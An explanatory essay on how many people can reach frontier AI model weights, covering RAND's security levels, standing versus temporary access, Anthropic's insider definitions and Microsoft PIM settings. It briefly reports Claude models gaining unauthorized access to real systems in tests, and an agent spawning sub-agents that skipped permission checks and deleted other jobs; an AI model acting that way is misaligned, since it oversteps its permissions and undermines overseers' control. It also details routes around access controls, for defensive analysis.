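# Counting who has access to frontier AI model weights when access is permanent, temporary or for emergencies only

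## Model weights and the kinds of permission a person can hold over them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a very long list of these numbers and a short description of how to combine them. Developers store the list as computer files, which take up terabytes for the strongest ("frontier") models. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers that do not publish their weights therefore keep the files on servers they control, sell use of the model through an online service, and restrict which employees can access the files.

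Outsiders who want to judge a developer's security often ask how many employees can reach the model weights. The answer depends on what "can reach" means, because many engineers have no permanent permission and get it for a few hours when a task requires it.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US nonprofit research institute RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at the time. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which the structure of the weights may reveal. A private copy runs without the developer's filters, usage monitoring and account bans, because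 these operate on the developer's service. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the thief's gain as "immediate, deployable capability", meaning the thief can run the model or retrain it for a new purpose without doing any research. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

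### Why people count heads

Anyone with access might steal the weights, and an outsider might take over their account. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a theft through any one person's access is one in a thousand per year. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft in a year among *n* people is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 2 percent for 20 people, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000.

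Some people with access pose more risk than others, and their risks are linked. A spy will prefer the administrator of the storage system to a new hire, and a single campaign of fake login pages can catch several colleagues at once. A headcount also leaves out thefts that involve no authorized person. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Still, a developer can count the people with access and reduce their number, which is not true of most other quantities that matter here.

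### What RAND recommends

The idea of putting a figure on access to model weights comes largely from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, who disagreed in particular about how many people should be authorized. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for instance to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND favored a reduction, and its newsletter listed this among the steps it thinks AI organizations can take right away.

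The study defines five security levels, each named for the attacker it should stop, and sketches a benchmark system for each. A rule introduced at one level still applies at every higher level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rules on who may reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees; no number |
| 2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | Only relevant employees, which includes the whole development team concerned; no number |
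| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people for three kinds of access; nobody has "persistent access" |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No third parties; no one person or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone; no alternative route to access if a key is lost |

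Numbers appear only at level 3 because the threat model for level 2 excludes insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Level 3 sets three caps, which are lower for more dangerous kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights, provided the machine tightly limits the rate of output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where no storage device may be brought in or taken out. Up to 20 may copy the weights. The caps do not count people who only query the model. RAND does not say whether the groups overlap, so the caps could allow from 100 people, if the smaller groups are part of the largest, to 170, if all three are separate.

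The first cap shows why headcount still matters when each person's access is narrow. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive an output allowance of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months to extract a 1-terabyte model, and 100 people pooling their allowances would need ten. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the full files, since a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. On that assumption, the 100 people could finish in a month if nothing else stopped them. RAND therefore proposes a ceiling on total output and a hard limit on the number of accounts with an allowance, giving 50 as an example. That number seems inconsistent with the cap of 100 people a few pages later. I read both figures as orders of magnitude, and RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete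 standard nor a compliance regime.

The 2026 study keeps RAND's original security levels 1 to 5 but renames them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5. A parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind the models. A developer that wants to protect its insights must first meet a suitable weight level and then add further measures. The two targets can differ, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company at WSL4 and ISL2. Because the new levels build on the old ones, the caps of 100, 50 and 20 remain the benchmark for weights.

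Level 3 is also roughly where the leading companies now stand. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level. This secondhand account covers only an overall rating and doesn't give the number of people with access to either company's weights.

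### One engineer's day under each arrangement

Ruth, an imaginary engineer, maintains the software that loads a model onto its servers. On most days she doesn't need access to the weights. Today a weights file fails to load, and she needs to read it between 10:00 and 11:30.

Under **standing access**, Ruth's permission is in force all the time, whether or not she uses it. She opens the file at ten and fixes the fault by half past eleven, but her account can still read the weights for the rest of the day, overnight and tomorrow, even if she doesn't open the file again.

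Under **just-in-time access**, Ruth starts with no permission in force, but she is an **eligible person**, meaning that the rules allow her to request it. At ten she files a request that names the fault, a colleague approves it, and the system lets her in for two hours. This single, time-limited grant is an **activation**. It expires automatically at noon, and if the fault returns at three she must ask again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such a control at ISL3 for administrators of systems that hold insights. Permissions are short-lived, tied to a stated justification, removed automatically and recorded for review. They pair this control with "privilege bracketing", under which staff do routine work from ordinary accounts and switch to a powerful one only for a specific task.

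**Zero standing privilege** means that nobody in the organization has standing access to the weights, and every use needs an activation. It would change nothing for Ruth, who already has to request access. But if a dozen storage administrators can read the files at any time, the company has just-in-time access for Ruth and standing access for the administrators. Even when nobody has standing access, someone can still change who is eligible, who approves requests or how long access lasts. This **policy administrator** may have no permission over the weights but still be able to arrange one.

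**Break-glass access**, named after the glass pane over a fire alarm, is an emergency procedure that skips the normal approval and lets someone in at once. Ruth would use it if the fault took the model offline at two in the morning and no approver answered the phone. The procedure should also alert the security team immediately and lead to a review afterwards. Not every security regime allows this. At level 5, RAND wants no alternative way in for anyone who has lost a key, and wants security rules to hold even while the system is down.

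RAND's phrase "no one has persistent access" does not correspond exactly to these terms. One of its examples is a permission that people must renew periodically. A permission that Ruth renews every three months would seem to satisfy that wording, even though her account could read the weights at any time between renewals. Zero standing privilege is stricter because it rules out such a permission.

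### The thief inside and the thief with someone else's account

Two threats run through any discussion of access, and they respond differently to the arrangements above.

One threat is that an authorized person steals the weights. Ruth might sell them, give in to blackmail, or have taken the job in order to steal them. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates as methods of attack. Ruth knows the systems, and her presence in them looks normal. But RAND also cites a US Defense Department finding that people had seen worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out.

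Concern about insiders rose in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The bugging case bears on weights only indirectly, because a hidden microphone records conversations and cannot copy terabytes of files.

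The other threat is an outsider who takes over an authorized person's account. In this case Ruth is a victim who types her password into a fake login page, or whose laptop has malicious software that acts in her name. The breach at the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, began with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program lacked a security fix that had been available for more than two years.

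Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this second threat with a fictional company where a researcher wants to see another team's secret training recipe. At ISL1, any logged-in employee can open the recipe, so an attacker needs to steal only one employee's password. At ISL2, only the team concerned and people with an explicit need can open it, so the same stolen password gives the attacker much less. The example concerns know-how, but the same reasoning applies to a file of weights. When fewer accounts can open the file, an attacker has fewer people to trick. RAND likewise says that measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as them.

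An intruder who takes over Ruth's account can read the weights immediately if she has standing access. If she is only eligible for temporary access, the intruder must request an activation and get it past an approver, or wait until Ruth obtains one for her own work. If Ruth herself is the thief, she faces the same approver but has a better chance of success, because she knows what a plausible request looks like and may have a real fault to cite. In both cases, her eligibility is useful to the thief, but less useful than standing access.

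RAND's caps don't make clear whether someone who could get access by asking counts as having it. Level 3 allows 100 people one kind of access, but the same passage recommends that nobody should have persistent access. If every permission lasts only a few hours, there may be times when nobody holds one, and the cap makes sense only as a limit on how many people may ask. If permissions last for months between renewals, the cap could instead refer to the people who currently hold one. A company with 15 permanent permissions and 200 eligible engineers would meet the cap if it covers only current holders, but exceed it if it covers everyone who may ask.

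## Reading what a developer says about who has access

No AI developer appears to have published the number of people who can reach its model weights. Instead, developers say in general terms that few employees have access, that a second person approves each request, or that the company has cut permanent permissions. Each statement covers only some people, and whether it covers Ruth, who has no current permission but may request one, depends on its wording.

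Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the most useful example. It has described access to its weights in several documents since 2024, and in two of them it states how it classifies people like Ruth. The wording differs between documents, and small differences add many people to the count or remove them from it.

### A definition in a footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, requires the company to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. At the third tier, ASL-3, Anthropic commits to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it lists include criminal hacker groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees".

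Anthropic promises to withstand theft by only some of its staff. Its list includes "internal employees", but a footnote limits the promise to strong controls against "basic" insider risk and leaves "sophisticated" insider risk outside the standard. Sophisticated risk comes from anyone inside who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or who "can request time-limited access" to them. The definition therefore puts people with standing access in the same class as people who are only eligible for temporary access, and Anthropic does not promise to stop either group at ASL-3.

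The definition separates sophisticated insiders from basic ones only by their permissions, although the labels suggest skill. A new engineer who may request two hours on a server counts as sophisticated, even without knowing how to smuggle out a terabyte, while a former intelligence officer who works in sales and can't request access counts as basic.

Some people fit the definitions badly. Anthropic describes a basic insider as someone who does not have persistent or time-limited access. Ruth meets that description on a day when she has requested nothing, but she also falls under the exclusion because she can request access. Anthropic presumably means the exclusion to apply, since the words "can request" would otherwise have no effect. Read literally, the footnote also counts as a basic insider a policy administrator who may not request access but can add names to the list of people who may.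 Anthropic would then be promising to withstand someone who could make an accomplice eligible, which I doubt anyone intended.

Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees under a government's control. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The policy's changelog gives two reasons for it, one for each of the dangers that trigger ASL-3:

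- One danger is that a model helps people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that this threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. It adds that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" does not change the risk much.
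- The other danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Here Anthropic worries mainly about the AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

Anthropic's argument rests partly on the size of the group, but it describes that size only as "relatively small". The policy also expects "weight access minimization" but sets no target for it. It names RAND's 2024 study as guidance to follow where appropriate, but does not adopt RAND's caps. The similar numbering can mislead, because RAND's level 3 covers insiders, whereas ASL-3 leaves out the insiders with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

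### When a broad definition helps the developer

Anthropic wrote its definition to specify whom it does not promise to stop. A broad definition makes that promise easier to keep, because Anthropic has fewer people to defend against. But it makes a developer look worse in a headcount, because more people are counted as having access.

If the company with 15 permanent permissions and 200 eligible engineers uses Anthropic's definition to say whose attacks it can't withstand, it excludes 215 people from its security promises. It would leave out the 200 eligible engineers if it announced that 15 people have access to its weights. Neither statement is false, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that they count different groups. Anthropic has not published a headcount, so it has not been inconsistent in this way. A developer that treats eligible people as insiders when it limits its promises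 should also include them when it reports how many people have access.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the change nine days after it took effect and one day after Anthropic announced that it was putting its ASL-3 protections into use. He pointed out that outsiders did not know what fraction of employees could get the access in question, and that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights". His first guess was that the phrase covers everyone who can work with the weights by any means other than a tightly restricted interface. That could be a high fraction of the staff at a company that mainly trains and runs models.

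Greenblatt could not say how large the group is, and neither can anyone else outside the company. The objection still has force because Anthropic's argument depends on the group being small, and half of the technical staff would not be a "relatively small" group.

Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized criminals while it was not protected against its own engineers, because criminals typically break in by taking over an insider's account, as the thief in the previous section did. The wording of Anthropic's promise is still consistent. The footnote excludes risk *from an insider*, but the promise covers a criminal gang that uses Ruth's account.

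In practice, the answer depends on how the gang got in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several controls that hinder an impostor more than they hinder Ruth. Staff log in with hardware keys, which do not work on a fake login page. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Each of these controls would stop a thief in another country who has Ruth's password, but none would stop an intruder who controls her approved laptop while she is at work. Anthropic tries to prevent that by allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices. If this fails, the intruder is in much the same position as Ruth, whom Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop.

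Greenblatt also argues that employees who understand security can judge their company's defenses by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Once the standard no longer covers theft by those employees, an engineer's discovery of an easy way to steal the weights no longer shows that the company is breaching its policy.

The timing also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic's defenses met the new standard but not the old one. He also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but would have cost too much to maintain.

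### From 50 people to 3,000

The only public figures for the size of Anthropic's class come from a November 2025 argument by Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, that Anthropic was violating its policy. Anthropic promises to withstand corporate espionage teams, and it offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centers. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own people would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights. He thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider one worth the risk in the following year.

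Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change had put this scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, including people at partner companies. This seemed to him a natural category because such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and because a company has its own motives to keep the group small and vet its members.

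Habryka answered that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. He guessed that Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others had imagined 50 to 100.

Both figures are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has confirmed neither. They differ by a factor of 20 to 60, mostly because of two points of wording and very little because of temporary permissions.

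One question is whether "insider" includes the staff of cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ many people who run data centers, and if even some of them count, they could far outnumber Anthropic's engineers. Karnofsky, however, expected most insiders to be at Anthropic, and he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

Access to weights also differs from access to systems. Habryka pointed out that the footnote concerns access to *systems that process* model weights, a much lower bar than authorized access to the weights. A technician who replaces faulty parts in a server has access to a system that processes weights, even if the technician has never had permission to read a file. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves. He had asked around and still did not know why the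 footnote used the broader phrase.

That answer reduces the headcount but means that Anthropic has promised protection against more attackers. If "sophisticated insider" means only someone with authorized access to the weights, the promise no longer excludes the technician, and Anthropic must be highly protected against a corporate espionage team that uses the technician's access. Karnofsky's impression was that it is, though he added that the judgment was not his to make. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said that the company also applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments. Habryka remained unconvinced and thought that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, still had both motive and opportunity.

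Whether the technician's access would help a thief is a technical question. A defender of the cloud providers cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. A headcount can't settle this, but the developer can state which answer it assumes. If it thinks the hardware protects the weights from the people who handle it, it can leave the technicians out of the count and say that it has.

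The guess of 2,000 to 3,000 in the exchange is not a usable estimate of how many Anthropic employees can request the weights. The guess of 50 to 100 doesn't separate people with standing access from those who are only eligible for access, so readers can't use it to work out how much counting eligible people raises the total.

### Two passages a page apart

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and published the first of its regular Risk Reports. The phrase "systems that process model weights" is still there, and two passages in the report's appendices now describe the excluded insiders differently.

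In the appendix that explains the protection levels, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights", without mentioning people who can request access. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders" in the appendix on weight security, on the next page, but a footnote there defines them as people who have persistent access or can request time-limited access.

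The passages agree if the footnote's definition of "sophisticated" applies to both, though the phrase about persistent access is then redundant because the definition already includes it. But someone who reads only the first passage has no reason to expect a special definition. They would give "sophisticated" its ordinary sense and conclude that Anthropic's promise excludes people with unusual skill and people with standing access. Ruth has neither, so they would think Anthropic promises to withstand her, when the footnote on the next page shows that it doesn't.

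I think loose drafting is the most likely explanation, but the difference still matters because Anthropic has been trying to move people from standing to temporary access. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and grant temporary access instead, after a colleague's approval. If nobody had standing access any longer, the promise in its shorter wording would cover every engineer without unusual skills, although many could still get to the weights by asking. Under the footnote, it would cover no more of them than before.

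The report also gives a new reason for the exclusion. In May 2025 Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it said that such protection would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The definition has hardly changed. The earlier reason implied that the size of the group made little difference to the risk, but if the company can't yet stop these people, their number is one of the main things an outsider would want to know.

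Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again left sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand them or the most capable state hackers. The post doesn't give the February definition of sophisticated insiders, which includes any engineer who is allowed to request access, so readers will probably think the term means only a few highly skilled spies.

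### A reduction without a number

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31, 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It describes how the company tightened its security, mostly through a company-wide effort that began in early April. The first result it lists is a reduction in the "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems where Anthropic keeps weights or customers' data.

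This is good news about standing access, but it is hard to say how good because Anthropic gives no figures for before or after. The statement also combines people's accounts with software accounts, and accounts that can access weights with accounts that can access customer data. It does not mention people who can request access.

Suppose a company starts with 200 accounts that have standing access. Sixty belong to engineers, with one account each, and 90 belong to programs. These 150 accounts can read the weights, while the other 50 can read only customer data. Nobody is eligible for temporary access yet. The company then removes standing access from 50 accounts, which it can do in several ways.

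| What the company does | Accounts with standing access | Engineers with standing access to weights | Engineers who have access to weights or can request it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Moves 50 engineers to temporary access | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| Removes all access from 50 engineers | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletes 50 unused program accounts | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Closes the 50 customer-data accounts | 150 | 60 | 60 |

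Either change would justify Anthropic's sentence and the claim of a 25 percent reduction, but only removing all access from 50 engineers lowers the number who can get to the weights. Moving them to temporary access still helps against an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. Since Anthropic planned in 2024 to replace standing access with temporary access, I would guess at least part of its reduction came from moving people to temporary access. In that case, the number of eligible people may have risen while the number with standing access fell.

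It makes sense for a developer to count automated accounts, but it should report them separately from people, because a combined total doesn't show how many people have access. Anthropic explains that its use of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had outgrown the usual methods of controlling access. The blog post about the August Risk Report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. A count of people would have recorded one person with access to that cluster and left out the agents.

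### Questions to ask

Anthropic's statements differ in their purpose, in the permissions they mention and in what the permissions are for.

| Statement | Purpose | Mentions permanent access? | Mentions people who can request access? | Access to what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Announce a plan | Yes, to remove it | No, but plans temporary grants | Model weights |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Limit a promise | Yes | Yes | Systems that process weights |
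| Anthropic, February 2026, on protection levels | Limit a promise | Yes | No | Systems that process weights |
| Anthropic, February 2026, on weight security | Limit a promise | Yes | Yes | Systems that process weights |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Report progress | Yes | No | Systems that contain weights or customer data |

Most developers' statements will be vaguer than these. A company may say only that it follows the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets no more permissions than its owner's work requires. That principle doesn't limit how many people can have access. If 500 people need the weights for their work, all 500 may have access.

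A company might announce that "fewer than 20 employees have access to our model weights". The company with 15 permanent permissions and 200 eligible engineers could truthfully say this by counting only the permanent permissions. Unless the developer explains its terms, it is safest to assume that the claim covers only the smallest group that would make it true. The following questions help to identify that group.

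1. What is the sentence for? If it limits a promise, a broad definition favors the developer. If it reports how few people have access, a narrow one does.

2. Does "have access" include people who can get it by asking? "Standing" and "persistent" leave them out. "Can request" brings them in. "Authorized" could mean either, because Ruth's employer has authorized her to ask but has not yet authorized her to read anything.

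3. Access to what? The weights, the systems that contain them and the systems that process them may each have a different set of people around them. Permission to query the model is something else again. In April 2026, according to the blog post on the August report, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, but nobody reached its weights.

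4. What can these people do with the weights? RAND's lowest cap is for people who can copy them, and a single total hides how many can.

5. Whose staff does the number include? "Employees" leaves out contractors, and it leaves out the cloud provider's technicians and administrators. The dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky shows that even "insiders" can leave this open.

6. Does the developer count people or accounts? One engineer may have three accounts, and five engineers may share control of one program that can read the weights. The number of accounts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people.

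7. Which models and which copies? Anthropic's February report lists Claude models on three commercial clouds and on Amazon's clouds for classified US government work. Developers also keep models that they never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff make heavy use of one such model. A figure for "our released models" would omit it.

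8. When did the developer count, and has the definition stayed the same since the last count? A fall from 60 people to 10 may mean that 50 people lost their access, or that they now have to ask for it.

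## Tracing how temporary access is requested, granted and ended

A developer that moves engineers from standing to temporary access needs software to handle their requests. Whoever configures it decides who may request access, what proof they must give, who must approve the request and when the access ends. Strict settings require a colleague to review a request before an engineer can reach the weights. If the settings instead let engineers grant themselves access with a few clicks every morning, temporary access hardly differs from standing access.

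Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains "two-party control", under which a second person must agree before an employee can reach model weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service it built to manage employees' permissions. Both descriptions are short and leave out many settings. Microsoft documents its commercial product, Privileged Identity Management (PIM), in far more detail, so that documentation is a good guide to the choices the two developers must have faced. PIM is part of Entra ID, Microsoft's service for logins and permissions. OpenAI uses Entra ID to identify people in its research systems, but it doesn't say that it uses PIM.

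| Step | Anthropic's two-party control | OpenAI's AccessManager | Microsoft's PIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Employees who need the weights | Not stated | People and groups that an administrator has made eligible |
| Proof of identity | Physical security key | Login through Entra ID | Extra check at activation, if the customer wants one |
| Reason | Required | Not stated | Optional |
| Approval | A second person, for each request | "Multi-party", for storage that holds weights | Optional |
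| Length of a grant | Limited, but not stated | Depends on the resource, not stated | Up to a cap of 1 to 24 hours |

### Becoming eligible

PIM grants permissions in bundles called roles. One role might let its holder read every file in a particular storage account. An administrator can give Ruth this role through an active assignment, which lets her use it without any further step, or an eligible assignment, which requires her to activate it first. The administrator also decides how long the assignment lasts.

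| | No end date | Start and end dates |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Ruth may activate the role whenever she likes | Ruth may activate the role between the two dates |
| Active | Ruth can use the role at any time | Ruth can use the role at any time between the two dates |

An active assignment with no end date is standing access, and so is one with start and end dates while it lasts. Activating an eligible assignment gives Ruth the same access as the permanent holders. Microsoft says there is "no difference in the access given" and that some people don't need it all the time.

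A count from such a system can be misread because "active" covers both people with active assignments and eligible people during an activation. A list of everyone whose role is active at eleven o'clock, while Ruth is repairing her file, includes her alongside the permanent holders, but a list made after noon leaves her out.

Ruth's eligibility continues past noon and may have no end date. If she moves to the billing software team, she can keep requesting access to the weights until somebody removes her eligibility. PIM customers can prevent this by requiring an end date on every eligible assignment.

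People can also become eligible without anyone considering them individually. PIM lets an administrator assign a role to a group, so if the group is "inference engineering", a new hire can request the weights from the first day on the team. An administrator can also give the group an active assignment and make people eligible to join it. The list of role holders then shows one group, perhaps with no members at that moment, while 30 engineers can activate their membership. Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management* recommends requiring approval where such a group gives its members roles in Entra itself. PIM also lets people be eligible as owners of a group, and owners can normally add other members.

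Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says who is eligible to request access. Anthropic applies its control to "any employee needing access to model weights", which may mean that only people on a list can ask, or that anyone can ask and the second person does all the screening. OpenAI lets employees search AccessManager for a resource, and an AI model (GPT-4 in 2024) suggests roles that would give access to it. The suggestions are meant to steer people away from broad, generic roles, and humans check them. This search makes most sense if employees can ask for roles that nobody assigned to them in advance. In that case, OpenAI may have no list of eligible people, and the number who can ask for a given role could be close to the number of employees with a login.

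### Making the request

Ruth requests a role, which determines what she can access. If the narrowest role that covers her broken file also covers every other model the company has trained, she gets access to all of them for a two-hour repair. PIM administrators can limit a role to particular resources, but this helps only if the models are stored separately enough for the limit to exclude the ones she doesn't need.

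In PIM, everyone assigned to a role follows the same rules, and those rules apply only to that role. Suppose the role "weights reader" requires approval, but the role "storage administrator", which can read the same files, does not. An engineer who is eligible for both can avoid approval by activating the storage administrator role. A developer that describes its approval process for weights should therefore describe the easiest way to get access to them, and an outsider has to ask whether it has done so.

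Next, Ruth proves who she is. Anthropic requires a physical security key, a device she plugs in or taps. For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, among its access controls. The timing of this check matters as much as its strength. PIM can require a second proof at activation, but Microsoft says users may see no prompt if they already gave one earlier in the session. An intruder who takes over Ruth's laptop after she has logged in could then activate her role without touching her phone or key. Customers can prevent this by requiring a different method at activation than at login, though one success covers later activations in the same session. Anthropic does not say whether Ruth must use her key again for every request.

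She also gives a reason, which Anthropic requires and PIM customers can choose to require. PIM customers can also ask for a support ticket number, but PIM doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so Ruth could enter the number for a fault she fixed last year. Unless the developer adds its own check, the reason restrains her only if someone reads it.

### Getting approval

Anthropic requires the second person to authorize access "at the time of the request", so Ruth cannot use a single approval from her manager to let herself in for the rest of the year. Anthropic says this control makes the weights less likely to be exposed if any one account is taken over.

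AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in that resource's policy, which OpenAI can make strict or flexible. Storage that contains weights requires "multi-party approval". OpenAI doesn't say how many people that means, or whether Ruth is one of them. The term could mean just Ruth and one colleague. In February 2026, Anthropic listed its own control under the heading "multi-party" and described it as approval by a second employee.

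Customers can set up PIM so that no approver is needed. Ruth can then use her role as soon as she has completed the other steps. This is still just-in-time access because the permission ends automatically, and a company that uses it can truthfully say that it has replaced standing access with temporary access. An approval rule at least requires a second person to approve the request, even if that person may judge it badly.

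PIM approvers don't need any role themselves, so someone with no permission over the weights can decide who gets to read them. That person will not appear on a list of people with access. If the customer names no approvers, the administrators who run the permission system approve requests. Microsoft advises naming at least two approvers, presumably so that someone can still approve requests when one of them is away.

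Anthropic's two-party approval for access to weights may have limits that the public can't see. In February 2026, the company attached a footnote to its description of this control and withheld part of the text on public safety grounds. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the August edition still lists the control, but it redacts caveats to six of its ten security controls and does not identify which six.

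### Receiving and using the permission

After approval, the software can either add the permission to Ruth's ordinary account or give her a separate, temporary credential. PIM adds it to her ordinary account, so the conditions for activating a role do not automatically apply to using it. In Microsoft's example, a user activates a role from a device that meets their company's security standard, then logs in to the same account from one that doesn't and uses the role there.

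An intruder already logged in to Ruth's account elsewhere therefore gains access to the weights when her colleague approves her repair. Microsoft's remedy is a second rule that checks the device or location when someone uses the role. Anthropic's restrictions on devices and network locations, described earlier, serve a similar purpose.

### When a grant ends

A PIM administrator can cap an activation at one to 24 hours, and Ruth chooses a duration within the cap. The two developers give no comparable figure. Anthropic's permissions last "only a limited period", and OpenAI's grants for sensitive resources expire after a specified time unless someone renews them. Either description could fit a limit of two hours or 90 days. At 90 days, an eligible engineer would need four or five approvals to keep access for a year.

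The one interval Anthropic publishes is for repeat authentication. Since at least February 2026, privileged cloud identities, the accounts with far-reaching powers over its rented computers, have had to authenticate again every hour. Anthropic says this is meant to limit how long stolen credentials are useful. The hourly check is separate from the end of a grant of access to the weights. If Ruth had permission for eight hours, she might have to prove her identity seven more times, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that a colleague would have to approve her again each time.

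When an activation expires, Ruth can start another. The role settings Microsoft describes don't limit how often she can do this. If she activates an eight-hour role every working day, she holds it for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24 percent. If each activation can last up to 24 hours and needs no approval, she could hold the role continuously by activating it once a day.

In PIM, to "extend" or "renew" means to prolong an assignment that has an end date. If Ruth's eligibility runs until December, she can ask to extend it shortly before it ends or to renew it afterwards. Microsoft requires an administrator to approve either request. So a company that reports it "renews access every year" may mean that it reviews once a year who is allowed to ask for access. OpenAI's "renewed" seems to refer to the grant itself.

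### Access that outlasts its grant

At noon the software withdraws Ruth's permission. Whether she loses access at noon depends on how the storage servers check it.

After a successful login, a system usually gives the user's computer a token, a string of characters that the computer sends with each later request. Many servers accept a token until the expiry time written into it, without checking whether the user's permissions have changed. If tokens last an hour and Ruth's computer receives a new one at 11:59, such a server would let her in until 12:59. Her access could therefore outlast its grant by up to the lifetime of one token. Short token lifetimes limit this extra time, and a developer can eliminate it by having servers check the current permission at each request.

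Open sessions cause a similar delay. Some systems check permission only when a person opens a file or connection. A program that Ruth starts at 11:50 may keep reading the weights through the afternoon, unless the software ends her running programs along with her permission.

She could also use the two hours to create a way back in. Depending on what her role allows, she might make a new account, copy a long-lasting storage key or generate a download link that works for anyone who has it. None of these ends automatically when her activation expires. A role that can read files but can't change permissions or handle keys prevents most of this.

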